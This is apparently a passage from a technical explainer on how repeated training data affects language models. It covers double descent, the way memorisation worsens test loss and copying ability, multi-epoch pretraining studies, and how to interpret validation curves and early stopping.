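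For a model with 800 million weights, repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times raised test loss the most. Although 90% of the text it trained on was unique, its test loss was nearly as high as that of a normally trained model with 340 million weights. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one very many times, did much less harm. The most harmful number of repeats was higher for smaller models. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million weights did only as well as models 55% of their size, while a model with a billion weights did as well as one 80% of its size.

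When 90% of the tokens were repeats, some runs with between 100 and 10,000 repeats showed the full epoch-wise double descent curve, with test loss falling, rising midway through training and falling again. When the share was 50%, test loss went through a long plateau instead of rising. The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which suggests that memorisation was the cause.

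A rough calculation by Hernandez and colleagues shows how a lower training loss can go with a worse model. They put the loss at about 2.0 nats per token for an 800-million-weight model and 2.2 for one half that size. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly but does only as well as the smaller model on everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so minimising the training loss favours the worse model. No unstable steps are needed.

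They suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated data but needs much of its capacity to do so. The capacity estimate from 2025 makes this less certain. By that estimate, the 100 million repeated tokens contain roughly a tenth of what an 800-million-weight model could store, yet the damage was like losing half the weights. Perhaps models store real text much less efficiently than random bits.

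Memorising also particularly harmed the models' general ability to copy. The group measured loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a model can predict well by copying. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models did as badly on this test as models up to three times smaller, but on ordinary test text the harm was equivalent to at most a 1.15-fold reduction in size. Induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, also worked less well.

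The second descent in these runs may depend on fresh text. Even when 90% of the tokens were repeats, the model trained on 10 billion new ones. Once it had memorised the repeated subset, the gradients from that text would have been small, so new text could have dominated the updates. An experimenter could test this by withholding new text once test loss peaks and checking whether the loss still falls. Hernandez and colleagues also did not study early stopping, dropout or weight decay, so their experiments don't show how much of the damage these ordinary precautions would have prevented.

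### Repeating all of the text

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from their results to predict that training on the same data just twice could harm models with hundreds of billions of weights, though they expected longer training to reduce the damage. Muennighoff and colleagues found repetition much less harmful when they repeated the whole dataset instead of a small subset. Their model with 8.7 billion weights had only 0.5% higher validation loss after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion. When they used 44 passes, loss rose midway through training.

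They also report epoch-wise double descent on 100 million tokens, with loss increasing at 200 epochs and then decreasing. But their plot compares separate models trained for different lengths of time, so it doesn't show loss recovering within a single run. The learning rate also fell over the full length of each run, so a model trained for longer had a different learning rate throughout.

*Galactica* (2022) describes something closer to a recovery within one run. The Galactica language models were trained for about four epochs on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text. In the models with 30 and 120 billion weights, validation loss repeatedly levelled off or rose and then declined, and the effect became stronger with each epoch. The developers stopped training the largest model when its loss rose at the start of the fifth epoch.

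Muennighoff's group thinks the Galactica team stopped training too soon. In the group's own runs with 8.7-billion-weight models, validation loss also rose slightly and temporarily at the start of new epochs. However, the group evaluated those models on only 2.1 million tokens, which probably made the curves noisier. Nobody continued the Galactica run, so we can't tell whether its last rise was temporary too.

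The newer runs mostly use far less text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens. For a model with 300 million weights and a loss of about 3.4 nats per token, the dataset contains roughly 3.3 bits per weight, so all of it might just fit within the model's estimated capacity. Validation loss rose when models had too many weights or trained for too many epochs. Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength made loss fall steadily with model size again, which supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument about regularisation. But the tuned recipe also limited training to 8 or 16 epochs, so the result doesn't show that strong weight decay would keep validation loss from rising however long training continued.

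In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model's validation loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, at epoch 16 of 100, then rose for the rest of the run. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a steeper rise for a model with 336 million weights trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss rose from 4.89 nats before epoch 5 to 7.61 after 32 epochs. Replacing some tokens with random ones reduced the final loss to 6.87, though each result comes from a single run.

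Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens, then rose while training loss kept falling. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models made the rise smaller and the minimum later, much like the ensembling results for images and the LLaMA-2 result described earlier.

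They also analysed random-feature models with as many features as examples, no label noise and infinitely small steps. In this theory, a single model's test error eventually grows in proportion to the square root of training time, with no second descent. Different random features produce different errors, so averaging four models cuts the growing part of the error to a quarter, which then takes 16 times as long to reach the same size. The growth doesn't continue in this way when the numbers of features and examples differ by a fixed ratio. The result shows that test error can also rise indefinitely without instability.

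The training method also matters. Masked diffusion trains a model to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, instead of only predicting the next one. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that a larger share of masked diffusion prevented overfitting when the training data was repeated 128 times, while no mixture of the two methods overfitted with four repetitions. However, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which draws on about 24,000 runs, finds that masked diffusion training for enough epochs raised validation loss for every model size and amount of data tested. Double descent appeared in a minority of cases, but across model sizes rather than during training.

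Language models might need more training before a second descent appears. Nakkiran's image networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs, and the loss in Muennighoff's comparison fell only beyond 200. To test this, someone could train a small language model for a few thousand epochs at a constant learning rate and record both its loss and its next-token error. Until then, there is little reason to expect a second descent when training on fully repeated text makes validation loss rise, but it remains possible.

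A model also doesn't always become less useful when its loss rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a next-token model with a billion weights that trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. It kept getting better at separating correct answers from wrong ones after its validation loss started to rise. The researchers suggest that the loss rose because the model had become overconfident about some pieces of text. Performance on coding tests did eventually get worse, but later than the validation loss did.

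### Reading a validation curve

No single curve is enough to identify the cause of a rise in loss or error, so it helps to record training loss on a fixed sample, validation loss and validation error.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation loss jump together, then start to recover within a few hundred steps | Unstable steps | Wait, but keep a checkpoint from before the jump |
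| Validation loss rises slightly at the start of a new epoch | Repeated text or a noisy measurement | Evaluate on more text and continue for part of the epoch |
| Validation loss climbs steadily while training loss falls | Memorisation | Save the best checkpoint, then try more data, fewer repeats or stronger weight decay |
| Validation loss climbs but error is flat or falling | Overconfidence | Rescale the probabilities and test the model on its intended task |

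A spike is worth waiting out only if the loss is recovering. If both losses stay high, going back to the earlier checkpoint is safer. Hernandez and colleagues raise the possibility that some spikes are very brief episodes of double descent, in which a model memorises an easy batch in one step. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a first test could measure the loss on that batch again just after the update. If the model had memorised the batch, its loss there would be unusually low while its loss on other text jumped.

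The most useful way to detect memorisation is to compare the model's loss on text it has seen repeatedly with its loss on similar text that it hasn't. A growing gap is a warning, especially if loss on the repeated text is approaching zero. This can happen even in a run meant to be a single pass, because web text often contains duplicates that the developers failed to remove.

Stopping early is most likely to miss a second descent when a large network can fit a training set that has a modest number of wrong labels. With more label noise, the first minimum can be the better stopping point, as in Stephenson and Lee's runs. Stopping early can also be a mistake when new data is still arriving, as in Hernandez's runs, or when the plan is to average several models. Yang's ensembles performed best later in training than the individual models did.

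An experimenter can save the checkpoint at the first minimum, which requires only storage, and continue training if there is enough computing time. For small image classifiers with noisy labels, a few hundred more epochs may be worth trying. For a language model trained only on repeated text, the evidence so far favours using the saved checkpoint and putting the remaining computation into a better-regularised run or a second model to average with it.
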